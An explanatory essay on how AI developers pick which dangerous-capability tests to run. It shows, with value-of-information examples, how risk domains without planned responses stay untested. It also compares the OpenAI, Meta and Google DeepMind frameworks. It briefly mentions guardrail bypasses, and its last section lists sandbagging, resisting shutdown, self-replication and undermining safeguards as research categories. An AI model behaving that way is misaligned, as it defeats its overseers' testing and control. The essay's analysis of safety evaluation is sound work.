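# Self-reinforcing neglect of AI risk domains without planned responses

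## How AI developers decide which dangers to test for

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities. A model that writes good software may be able to break into computers, and a model that tutors biology students may be able to help someone make a weapon. Each kind of danger is called a *risk domain*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists domains ranging from cyberattack and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to psychological manipulation, deception and AI systems that do AI research. No developer can test every model with equal care in all of these, so a common rule is to run the tests whose results could change what somebody does. The rule is sensible, but it may leave a danger untested because nobody has a plan for it, and the lack of testing can then keep anyone from making a plan.

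A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, to find out whether it could cause or enable harm. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes its definition of a capability from philosophy: a system has one when it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". The condition matters because developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, which hides abilities without removing them. Testers therefore often use a special copy of the model that refuses less. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists this among good practices in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

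A developer's *safety framework* is its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all published one by April 2025. The central part of a framework is the *capability threshold*, a level of ability, described in the framework, at which the developer must act.

### One test, from threat to safeguard

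Developers have worked this out furthest on paper for biological weapons. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such commitments in 2023, works through a single case.

Most people who might want to make a biological weapon lack the expertise and would struggle to find an expert adviser. A good enough model could fill that role. Karnofsky derives a threshold from this threat. A model reaches it if it can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

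The ideal way to test whether a model helps untrained people make and release a biological weapon would be to have determined novices attempt it with basic equipment and the model, and compare them with a group that has everything except the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes, and the Frontier Model Forum describes three. In a threat simulation, novices carry out a harmless version of the key steps, some with the model and some without. A bottleneck assessment tests the model on only one skill that experts think keeps amateurs from succeeding, such as troubleshooting virology work in the laboratory. A relative assessment compares the new model's scores on general biology questions with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. This is the cheapest of the three, and a model that scores lower than the older one usually needs no further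 testing.

Comparing the score with the threshold is harder than it sounds. In bottleneck assessments, developers often use human expert performance as the benchmark. If a novice using the model still does much worse than an expert, they conclude that the obstacle remains. This conclusion assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. Karnofsky also recommends a buffer, so that safeguards take effect when tests suggest a model is close to the threshold, before it has clearly crossed it.

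Different tests of the same danger can give different results. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial in which 153 people did laboratory work, and access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a multistage task. Making a virus takes more than written instructions. But a trial of 153 people could miss a modest effect, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

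In Karnofsky's example, a developer that decides its model has reached the threshold must apply two safeguards. It may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even store it, until it can.

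### Why testing effort is scarce

Wei (2025), in *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk on the work of the research organisation RAND, ranks four kinds of test by how realistic they are. Multiple-choice questions are the least realistic, followed by open-ended questions, long tasks that the model has to complete over many steps, and studies that measure how much a model helps real people. More realistic tests require more money, time and expertise.

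The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a developer can finish a relative assessment within days. A bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the candidate model, and longer if they find something worrying. The Forum calls threat simulations "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that developers can run one for every model. Developers also hire outside specialists for the more complex assessments, and the testers need computing power and reliable access to the model. New tests are expensive to build as well. When the funder Open Philanthropy invited proposals in early 2025 for better tests and testing methods, it expected typical grants of $0.2 million to $5 million over six months to two years.

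A developer that spreads its testing budget across every conceivable danger, giving each only a quick test, may learn little about any of them. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), practitioners at the evaluation company Pattern Labs, warn in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that a single excellent test rarely settles anything and that many poor ones are mostly uninformative too.

Testing for a danger also takes more work as models improve. An easy test is useful only while models fail it, since failure suggests that they could not manage the dangerous task either. Once a model passes, the developer needs a harder test. A speaker in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* points out how difficult it is to make a convincing case, from a handful of examples, that a model cannot do something. The Singapore Consensus notes that some developers have been unable to rule out harmful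 biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their own models. If so, the domains that developers already test will probably take a growing share of the effort, leaving less for new ones.

### Choosing tests by what they could change

*Decision relevance* is the degree to which a test result could change what someone does. Professional evaluation designers put it near the top of their advice. Gekker and colleagues tell designers to settle which decisions depend on a test before they build it or work out the threat, capability and threshold.

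In their running example, starting from the decision spares testers from having to cover all of cybersecurity. An official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that could help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official is concerned with one jurisdiction over the coming year. If that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, testers can leave out nuclear scenarios. Because the official is worried about insiders, who already know the network, testers can also leave out the skill of scouting it from outside. The remaining question, whether the system can write code that moves through the internal network and does damage in 10% of attempts, is narrow enough to test.

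Wei's version of the rule, written for people who test on behalf of governments, is that policymakers must care about the capability a test demonstrates and be able to act on it. He accepts that choosing tests by their relevance to decisions may lead evaluators to test capabilities that are "not the most concerning in isolation" because those connect to policymakers' existing priorities and powers.

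The argument for testing only for dangers with a planned response is that the results can change what a developer does. Suppose a developer has two weeks before a release and enough staff for one more serious test. It could test whether the model helps novices with a virus protocol, knowing that a high score would bring in stronger filters and tighter security. Or it could test whether the model can talk lonely people out of their savings, though it has no threshold for that danger, no safeguard in preparation and no executive who would delay the release over it. The release would go ahead unchanged whatever the savings test found, so the standard value-of-information calculation gives that test a value of zero. Choosing the savings test in order to treat the dangers equally would be a mistake, because the virus test might have protected people.

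Another argument for tying tests to planned responses is that it imposes discipline. Karnofsky argues in the Carnegie Endowment primer that a commitment to act gives test designers a "clear, action-relevant goal". People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does, and for those who expect it late or never, the commitment requires little beyond the tests. Gekker and colleagues add that experts should argue about the threshold while they design the test, not when the results are in. That seems right to me, because a result without an agreed meaning is easy to explain away in release week. Tests also protect people only if someone acts on the results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, counts it as a failure of evaluation when other priorities override an accurate result.

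*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic from the campaign group ControlAI, takes the rule much further. The critic argues that evaluations make sense only where regulation exists to act on them, and that since it does not exist, testing draws effort away from passing it. But developers sometimes act on results under their own rules. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack in the company's own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and therefore required stronger safeguards. The critic could fairly reply that a company can rewrite its own rules. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was doing so.

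### Planned responses

The rule depends on *planned responses*, which are actions that a developer or government has decided in advance to take if a test gives a particular result. This planning is further along in some risk domains than in others.

In some domains, the developer already has a response ready. For example, it may have a system that monitors requests for help with weapons, which it would switch on or tighten after a worrying test score. In these domains, even a test in the last days before release can matter.

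For some dangers, no adequate response exists yet, but someone could build one in time. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, lists safeguards that take long preparation and perhaps new inventions, including security strong enough to protect model weights from capable thieves and refusals that users cannot bypass through prompting. Making refusals this reliable is far from a solved problem. The Singapore Consensus cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 AI systems in commercial use. According to the Carnegie primer, Anthropic had to greatly increase hiring in several teams to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next level of safeguards on schedule. A test result that arrives a year before release can prompt this work, whereas the same result a week before can do little except delay the release.

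Other domains have no planned response at all. I think this is usually because nobody has decided which result would be bad enough to justify delaying a release, rather than because nobody would know how to counter the danger. Delay takes no engineering, and Karnofsky's commitments include it as the fallback when safeguards are not ready. A developer could adopt that fallback for manipulation tomorrow. Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, wants safety tests to motivate useful responses, so he tells anyone who does not know what action a test should trigger that working out the action is often more valuable than building the test, adding: "Often nobody else will!"

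### The loop

If Ngo is right that nobody else will, a risk domain without a planned response may be stuck. The argument goes like this:

1. Nobody has planned a response to the danger, so no test result would change a decision, and a developer that follows the rule does not run the tests.
2. Nobody runs the tests, so no evidence appears of how dangerous models have become in that domain.
3. No evidence appears, so nobody can justify the cost of planning a response.

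This neglect can persist without anyone being careless or cynical. Testers spend their limited time on dangers that already have planned responses, because those results can affect decisions. Managers don't plan for dangers that nobody has shown them, so testers neglect the same dangers again with each new model.

That is a claim about how people behave, and any of its links could be weak. Developers may run some tests for reasons unrelated to a pending decision. Evidence can also come from outside evaluations, and Ngo himself expects model releases, demonstrations and near misses to do more than evaluations to move people to act. At least one case, biological weapons, seems to contradict the idea that missing evidence leads to missing plans. Developers wrote thresholds for these weapons in 2023 and 2024, when, in Karnofsky's judgement, even the best models probably could not yet make much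 difference to an attacker. Experts' analysis of the threat was apparently enough, without an alarming test score.

Developers have treated persuasion less consistently than other risks. In December 2024, Karnofsky included it among six capabilities that might deserve commitments in advance. OpenAI dropped it from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September.

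## Why a test without a planned response is valued at zero

A developer that skips a manipulation test because no result would change the release is applying the *value of information*, an idea that statisticians and engineers worked out in the 1960s for factory inspections and construction bids. It is the expected gain from deciding after learning a result instead of before, so a test that can't change the decision has a value of zero. This reasoning is sound, but the value depends on which possible actions the developer lists before calculating it. With a longer list, the same test can be well worth running.

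### Value of information

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) is written for people who must make a decision under uncertainty and can pay to learn more first. In one example, a buyer has to accept or reject a lot of 1,000 items, an unknown number of them defective, and may inspect any number of them beforehand. The book describes this as a game against chance, in which the buyer chooses how many items to inspect, chance determines how many of those are defective, the buyer accepts or rejects the lot, and chance then determines how many items in the whole lot are defective.

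The buyer reasons backwards from each possible result of the inspection, working out which choice would then be best. A result that would leave his original choice unchanged is worth zero, and one that would lead him to a better choice is worth the improvement. The inspection is worth the average of these values, weighted by how likely each result is, and the buyer should inspect if that average exceeds the cost.

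In a 1966 paper called "Information Value Theory", the engineer Ronald Howard described a construction company bidding for a government contract that will go to the lowest sealed bid. He asked what the company should pay to learn the lowest rival bid in advance. Knowing that figure, the company could bid just below it, or stay out if the price would not cover its costs. The information is worth the company's expected profit with it minus its expected profit without it. Learning the figure after the bids are in would be worth nothing, because the company could no longer act on it.

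For dangers it is easier to count losses than profits:

value of a test = expected loss of the best action now − expected loss when the action is chosen after the result

In symbols, with *a* for an action, *r* for a test result and *L(a)* for the loss that follows from an action:

V = minₐ E[L(a)] − Eᵣ[ minₐ E[L(a) | r] ]

E stands for an average weighted by probability, and min picks the action with the smallest expected loss. In the term before the minus sign, the developer chooses one action based on what it believes today, while in the term after it, the developer chooses an action for each possible test result.

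V is never negative, because a developer can always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, also teaches that no test is worth more than perfect information. The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* present a related theorem that if an experiment costs nothing and its outcome might change the decision, it is strictly better to wait for the outcome.

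The theorem requires that the test's result might change the decision. Suppose the developer's list has only one entry, to release the model as planned. Then min is taken over a single option both before and after the result. The loss from releasing, averaged over all possible results, equals the expected loss from releasing without the test, so the two halves of the formula cancel and V is zero. This is true however accurate the test is and however terrible the harm.

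### One example, with and without a response

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and that releasing a model with that capability would cause 100 units of harm. Costs are measured in the same units. A perfect test costs 1. A response, such as a monitoring system that blocks most misuse, costs 15 to apply and removes 80% of the harm.

| Action | Loss if the model is dangerous (10%) | Loss if it is safe (90%) | Expected loss |
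|---|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Release with the response | 35 | 15 | 17 |

The 35 is the 15 for the response plus the 20 of harm that it fails to prevent.

If nobody has a response, only the first row exists. The expected loss is 10 with or without the test, so the test is worth 0 and the developer that runs it is 1 worse off.

Now suppose the response is ready. A developer that applied it to every model would lose 17 on average, against 10 for doing nothing, so a developer that cannot test should release as planned. A developer that can test applies the response only to a dangerous model. It loses 35 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, which averages 3.5. The test is therefore worth 10 minus 3.5, or 6.5, which leaves a gain of 5.5 after the cost of testing. The danger is the same as before, and the test has value only because the developer can now act on the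 result.

The 6.5 is also the most that any study could be worth here. Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that it is never worth spending more on information than the expected loss from deciding without it, compared with deciding with perfect knowledge. With these numbers, a manager can turn down a proposed manipulation study costing 8 without asking how good it is.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose this one catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test flags 70 of the dangerous ones and 90 of the safe ones, so more than half of its alarms are false. The developer should still respond to every alarm, because a flagged model has a 44% chance of being dangerous and the response costs only 15. The 160 responses cost 2,400. The 70 dangerous models caught still cause harm of 20 each, or 1,400, and the 30 missed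 cause harm of 100 each, or 3,000. The total is 6,800, or 6.8 per model, compared with 10 per model without the test, so the test is worth 3.2 per model.

The harm from false alarms may exceed the 15 in the table. Gekker and colleagues warn that a test that is too strict can lead to needless restrictions on useful models, and that people may then stop trusting it before a real danger appears.

A test is worth most when the decision is a close call. Without a test, the developer releases as planned at a 10% chance of danger, but should apply the response to every model once the chance passes about 19%. Above that point, a test saves money only by sparing safe models the response. With the response ready, a perfect test is worth about 12 at the turning point and only 1.5 at a 90% chance of danger. So a developer that already treats a domain as dangerous and has its safeguards switched on also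 has a good reason to test less.

The harm of 100 falls on everyone, but a developer may count only the part it bears through lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. If it counts a fifth of the harm, the response saves it 16 at a cost of 15, and the perfect test is worth 0.1. If it counts less than about 19%, the response costs more than it saves, and the test is worth zero to it even with the response fully built. Two people who count different shares of the harm can therefore both do this calculation correctly for the same model and disagree about whether to test.

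### Designing the response after the result

The zero in the first case depends on the assumption that a developer without a response today will not have one later. Suppose instead that it could design one after a positive result, at a cost of 20 on top of the 15 for applying it. A dangerous model then costs 20 for the design, 15 for the response and 20 in remaining harm, or 55. That is much less than the 100 lost without a response, so a developer that learned its model was dangerous would design one. The expected loss with a perfect test is 5.5, so the test is worth 4.5, several times its cost, even though no response was planned beforehand.

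On these numbers, designing the response first would still be a mistake, because it would cost 20 for certain and gain at most 6.5, the value of a test when a response is ready. A manager can reasonably refuse to fund a full response to a danger that is probably absent, so the step in the loop from missing evidence to missing plans can be correct. The mistake here is the step from missing plans to missing tests, because a developer that tests first pays for the design only in the one case in ten where it needs it.

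The formula is the same, but the list of actions now includes "design a response and apply it". Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote that any analysis begins with "a purely intuitive selection" of the actions that seem worth considering, and that formal methods can only choose among those. A developer that leaves out every action it has not yet prepared will therefore value the test at zero, and the precision of the arithmetic makes that zero look like a finding about the test when it comes from the omission.

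They also used "decision" very broadly. Even when scientists run an experiment with no immediate action in mind, they count the choice between accepting a theory and researching it further as a decision. By that standard, starting work on a response is an action, and so is running a better test.

Withholding the model is also a response. Suppose that it would cost the developer 60 in lost business and prevent the whole harm. Nobody would withhold every model to avoid an expected loss of 10. But a perfect test would let the developer withhold only the dangerous ones, for an expected loss of 6, so the test would be worth 4 even if no engineer found a safeguard. For the test to be worth zero, the developer would have to be willing to release a model that it knew to be dangerous. Some developers might be, but that is much harder to defend than having no plan.

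The case for testing without a planned response is weaker when the test is unreliable. The test that catches 70% of dangerous models and flags 10% of safe ones would flag 160 of 1,000 models. If nobody has designed a response yet, designing and applying one costs 35 per flagged model, or 5,600 in total. The responses fail to prevent 1,400 of harm, and the dangerous models the test misses cause another 3,000, which brings the total to 10,000. Leaving all 1,000 models untested would also cost 10,000, so the test is worth nothing. The cost of responding to the 90 false alarms cancels the benefit of catching dangerous models.

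A developer can avoid most of this waste by answering an alarm with a more careful test. Suppose that a perfect test costs 5 and the unreliable one costs 1. Running the perfect test on every model would lose money, since it is worth only 4.5 per model. Running it on only the 160 flagged models costs 800. The developer then designs responses for the 70 that are dangerous, at a total loss of 3,850, and loses another 3,000 from the 30 dangerous models that the first test missed. With 1,000 for the first round of tests, the total is 8,650, which is 1,350 better than not testing. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this the sequential mode of analysis, in which the result of one experiment determines whether to run the next. It suits a neglected danger well, because a closer look is itself a planned response, and one that any developer can prepare.

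The formula also leaves out everyone except the person deciding. A developer may have no use for a result that a government, a customer or a rival company could act on. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought a scientist who reports an experiment cannot know every decision it will bear on, so should publish enough for readers to do their own calculations. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, list further uses of testing, such as learning why a system is dangerous, predicting new sources of risk and looking for ways to reduce them. All of these could change someone's later decision, but a developer that counts only this month's release will miss them.

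### When neglect is correct

A response that nobody has designed yet takes time, and harm may occur in the meantime. Let *f* be the share of the harm that happens before the response is ready. The response can then prevent only 80% of what is left. For a dangerous model the loss rises from 55 to 55 + 80*f*, and since one model in ten is dangerous, the value of the perfect test falls to

4.5 − 8*f*

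If a quarter of the harm comes too early to prevent, the test is worth 2.5. At about 44%, it is worth 1, which is what it costs, and above that it isn't worth running. Above 56%, even a developer that knew its model was dangerous would not build the response, because the response would cost 35 and prevent harm worth less than that. The test's value is then zero again, this time correctly.

The value of a late safeguard therefore depends on how the harm arrives. If a model helps swindlers deceive people, the losses probably build up month by month, and a safeguard that arrives half a year late could still prevent most of them. If the danger is a single attack soon after release, a late safeguard prevents nothing. The type of release matters too. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add filters at any time, but it cannot recall published weights, so *f* is close to 100% for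 any response that depends on controlling the model. A test for a model with published weights has to come early enough for the developer to finish the response, or cancel the publication, before release.

Tests can also come too late because the testers have fallen behind. Bova and colleagues model a set of tests as an estimate of the highest level of danger a system can reach. If the tests for severe dangers are weak or missing, the estimate is too low, and a developer learns late that its model has crossed a threshold. They advise testers who are building up gradually to divide their effort between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers, which limits how long a crossing can go unnoticed. In the example, a longer delay means a larger *f*.

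Neglect is also correct when no response could work. If the best conceivable safeguard removed 35% of the harm instead of 80%, it would save 35 and cost 35, and a perfect test for the danger would again be worth nothing. Persuasion may be a hard case because a filter has little evidence to use when a manipulative message looks like ordinary advice. But "no response could work" is a much stronger claim than "nobody has designed one". A developer that relies on the stronger claim should be able to explain which responses it considered and why each would fail, including withholding the model.

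Some obstacles have nothing to do with engineering. Bova and colleagues argue that competition between developers can stop anyone from building up good tests and can prevent people from acting on good estimates when they have them. If a company would lose its market by delaying, withholding a model might cost it 150 instead of 60, and a test whose only use was to support withholding would be worth nothing to that company. Neglecting the test is then a correct calculation, given the company's bad position. Better tests won't change that, but a rule that also applied to its competitors might.

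Finally, a test can be worth more than it costs and still be worth less than another test. A developer with time for only one serious test should choose a virus test worth 6.5 over a manipulation test worth 4.5. The arithmetic therefore doesn't show that developers should test for everything, but it does change how they should justify leaving something out. If they value the manipulation test at zero, they will never choose it over another test. If they value it at 4.5, they should choose the virus test this time but switch once the chance that the virus test finds anything has dropped to 3%, when that test is worth about 2. A developer could also reserve part of its budget for unexplored domains, so that tests there don't compete with the others.

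### Keeping options open

Besides deciding whether to buy a test, the developer can choose between actions that leave room for a later response and actions that do not. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this choice in a 1974 paper on whether to develop a natural area when the value of preserving it is uncertain. Developing the land is irreversible, whereas a decision to wait can be reversed the next year. They showed that if better information is coming, the case for irreversible development is weaker than its expected benefits suggest, even for a decision maker who does not mind risk. The ability to act on what one learns later has a value of its own, which economists call *option value*, or quasi-option value in the form that Arrow and Fisher described.

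Suppose the developer runs no test and would learn of a danger only from reports of misuse, after a quarter of the harm had occurred. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can still respond. The total loss from a dangerous model is then 75, made up of 25 in early harm, 35 for the response and 15 in later harm. If the developer has published the weights and no response can reach them, the loss is the full 100. With a 10% chance of danger, keeping the model on the developer's servers is worth 2.5. Publishing needs to bring at least that much benefit to be worthwhile, and it may well do so, but a developer that assumes it will never respond to anything would leave the 2.5 out of its decision.

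Option value also applies to planning. Imagine a domain where designing a response from scratch takes so long that half of the harm occurs before it is ready. A perfect test is then worth 0.5 and costs 1, so the developer turns it down. An engineer proposes sketching the response in advance, also for 1, so that only a quarter of the harm would occur before it was ready. The developer turns that down too, because the sketch would go unused without a test to trigger it. Each refusal is correct when the proposal is judged alone, but the sketch and the test together cost 2 and are worth 2.5.

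The loop is hardest to break in this case because nobody has miscalculated or overlooked an action they could take alone. The testing team and the safeguards team each see a proposal that is not worth doing on its own. Someone has to consider both proposals together, and in a company where the teams have separate budgets, there may be no such person.

Option value does not justify unlimited preparation. A developer could imagine twenty neglected dangers, and a sketch and a test for each would cost 40 in total. In this example, the sketch and test together are worth only 0.5 more than they cost. If the danger were slightly less likely, at 8%, they would be worth 2, exactly their cost.

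### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Nobody knows that the chance of a dangerous capability is 10%, or that the harm is 100, and there is especially little evidence for these numbers when nobody has tested for the danger. Someone who wants a bigger testing team can set the harm at 1,000. A developer without a test should then design a response and apply it to every model, for an expected loss of 55. A perfect test would cut that loss to 23.5, so the test is worth 31.5. Someone who wants to ship soon can set the chance at 1%, which makes the test worth 0.45, less than it costs. If the answer depends entirely on who chooses the numbers, a critic may fairly ask what the calculation adds.

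Raiffa and Schlaifer note that when an experiment already has plenty of data, people with different starting beliefs will often reach the same conclusion, so the initial guess matters little. But they stress that the choice of whether to collect any data at all "must always depend critically on the prior distribution", meaning what the decision maker believes beforehand. In their view, the decision maker still has to state a best judgement, however much he would like more evidence for it.

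A developer that declines to guess the chance of danger and skips the test is still acting as if that chance were low, the harm small, or every response useless, without writing down which. It can do better by working backwards from the cost of the test to the chance of danger that would justify running it. If the harm is 100 and a response would be designed afterwards without delay, the perfect test is worth running when the chance of danger is above about 2%. If a quarter of the harm would come too early for the response to prevent, the chance has to be above 4%, and if half would, above 20%. People who could never agree on a single probability may agree on whether it is above or below 4%.

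The answer is more sensitive to the size of the harm. If the chance stays at 10%, the test with an improvised response is worth running only if the harm is above about 56. That is little more than half the original guess, and estimates of harm from something like mass manipulation could easily differ by a factor of ten. The example therefore cannot settle whether any real developer should run such a test, but can only show where people disagree. People who think the harm is 30 and people who think it is 300 would both be right to act on their own estimates, and they have little chance of finding out who is closer unless someone runs the test.

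## Which rules admit a risk domain to a safety framework

Developers settle much of this disagreement in advance by listing risk domains in a safety framework. A listed domain gets regular tests and a planned response, regardless of how likely anyone thinks the danger is. Unlisted domains compete for whatever time the testers have left. Some rules for adding a domain require only that someone has thought carefully about the danger. Others are hard to meet unless someone has already tested for it, so they can prolong the neglect of untested domains.

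### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) lists Tracked Categories, the domains that have thresholds, regular tests and required safeguards. A capability belongs on the list if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

| Criterion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a chain of causes leading from the AI capability to severe harm |
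| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A believable threat in the domain would cause severe harm |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with attackers of that kind, using tools such as those of 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would repair it |

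OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A fraud that took $1,000 from each victim would have to hit 200 million people to cause even $200 billion in damage. OpenAI set the bar this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles many lesser harms through its other safety work. But the definition covers only casualties and money, so it can't be used to weigh a harm such as a stolen election, which has no obvious death toll or dollar value.

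Three domains are on the list: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research.

### What a domain gains by passing

For each Tracked Category, OpenAI sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a model with "Critical" capability opens a new route. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and while it is developing a Critical one.

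Every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment, and OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may be near a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can request deeper work such as laboratory studies. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and to publish its evaluations for each Tracked Category with major deployments.

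None of these commitments covers a domain that is not on the list. Every new frontier model requires testing, but an update to an existing model requires it only if the update could plausibly reach a threshold. An update that made a model much better only at something OpenAI does not track would therefore not require testing.

Even a tracked domain may lack a detailed planned response. A critic's post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote instead that it would halt further development until it had specified the safeguards. A developer could adopt this fallback of delay for any domain.

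The Critical threshold helped slow work on OpenAI's model Astra in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical for cyberattack. OpenAI then required its strictest security for work on Astra and monitored all use of the model with tools. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. A security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also contributed to the slowdown. No test result in an untracked domain could have set off this process.

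### Criteria that can feed the loop

"Measurable" is the criterion most likely to keep a neglected domain neglected. OpenAI requires that it "can construct or adopt" suitable tests, so the tests need not exist yet, and a neglected domain could qualify as soon as someone described a workable one. But *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), published the same day, describes Tracked Categories as areas where the company has "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". If a domain needs both before it joins, it must already have the evaluations and safeguards that joining would bring. The difference may only be loose wording, but no wholly new domain joined the list that April. The closest was self-improvement, which OpenAI had previously tracked as part of a broader category, Model Autonomy.

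A good argument for the criterion is that a threshold nobody can test for will never trigger anything. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, whom Fortune (2025) did not name, defended the company's handling of persuasion partly by arguing that the risk is difficult to evaluate before deployment.

However, a safety framework can include a domain even when its risk is hard to measure. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic admitted that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", but kept it, revising it in April and again in July 2026. Poor measurement leads to self-reinforcing neglect only when a developer treats it as a reason to leave a danger out, and a developer that considers the danger important enough can work on improving the measurement instead.

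The criterion "instantaneous or irremediable" excludes only harms that are both slow and repairable, such as those that build up over several years and that new laws or product changes could reverse. A sudden harm passes even if people could repair the damage, and a slow harm passes if nothing could undo it.

OpenAI wants its criteria to pick out the risks it should prepare for in advance, and this criterion suits that purpose. Advance preparation is most valuable when there will be no second chance. If a harm develops slowly, a developer can design the response after a bad test result and still prevent most of the damage.

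That reasoning depends on somebody running the test. But Tracked status combines regular tests with advance safeguards, so a domain that could reasonably go without the safeguards loses the tests as well. If OpenAI separated the two, it could test for slow harms at each release and put off safeguards until a result justified them.

Calling a harm repairable is also a forecast, and it is hard to make well when nobody has measured the harm. Societies repair the damage they notice, and without tests a slow harm may go unnoticed until repair has become expensive. In the meantime, the lack of visible damage will seem to confirm the forecast.

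### Criteria that mostly do not depend on tests

Severity is largely a judgement about which outcomes are bad enough to count. More tests of how well a model writes student essays, for example, would never show that cheating kills thousands of people. A domain excluded for low severity is outside the self-reinforcing loop, because its low stakes explain the neglect. The exception is a harm whose size depends on how capable models become. Whether fraud is a nuisance or an economic disaster, for instance, may depend on what a model can do.

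Showing that a risk is plausible requires analysis, which can come before any test result, as it did for biological weapons. OpenAI also does not require that anyone has been hurt, and writes that new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

To decide whether a risk is "net new", OpenAI compares the outcome with what people could do using earlier tools, and gives 2021 as an example. If it compared each model with the latest rival models instead, a danger could drop off the list simply because every company's model had acquired it. Experts can often apply the criterion without testing when the risk is a weapon that amateurs could not make in 2021. For old harms such as propaganda and fraud, somebody has to measure whether AI makes them much cheaper or larger. So "net new" can also reinforce neglect, but only of harms that people could already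 cause.

### How Meta and Google DeepMind choose

OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework as a partial source of its own criteria. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks by the research non-profit METR, quotes the relevant rules. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, describes threat scenarios that could produce them, and sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. These rules clearly resemble OpenAI's criteria, since a threat scenario is a plausible causal path, a catastrophic outcome is severe, and a scenario that a model uniquely enables is net new.

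One catastrophic outcome in Meta's safety framework is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to attackers with low or moderate skill. In one scenario leading to it, small groups of such people can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. Meta can write both descriptions before it has a test for either. Meta commits to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the risk cannot be reduced.

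Google DeepMind also works backwards from harm. It identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then asks what minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. The company calls this threshold a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Once the threshold is set, the developer needs a test to tell whether a model has reached it, so testers can be asked to build one for a domain that has no mature tests. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 despite the difficulty of measuring it.

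Analysts who work back from harm can follow only the paths they foresee, and an unfamiliar danger may have no obvious path until a test or an accident reveals one. But a developer can foresee more of these paths by hiring people to think about a domain, which costs far less than building a full set of tests.

### Research Categories

Between the Tracked Categories and the domains outside its framework, OpenAI has a middle tier. Research Categories are areas that could cause or contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the five criteria. There are five:

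- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, or performing differently in tests than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, make copies, resist shutdown and gather resources by illegal means
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI commits to developing threat models for these areas, working towards rigorous tests and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and considers whether the evidence justifies a change. OpenAI does not promise thresholds, tests at every release or a date for deciding whether to promote a category.

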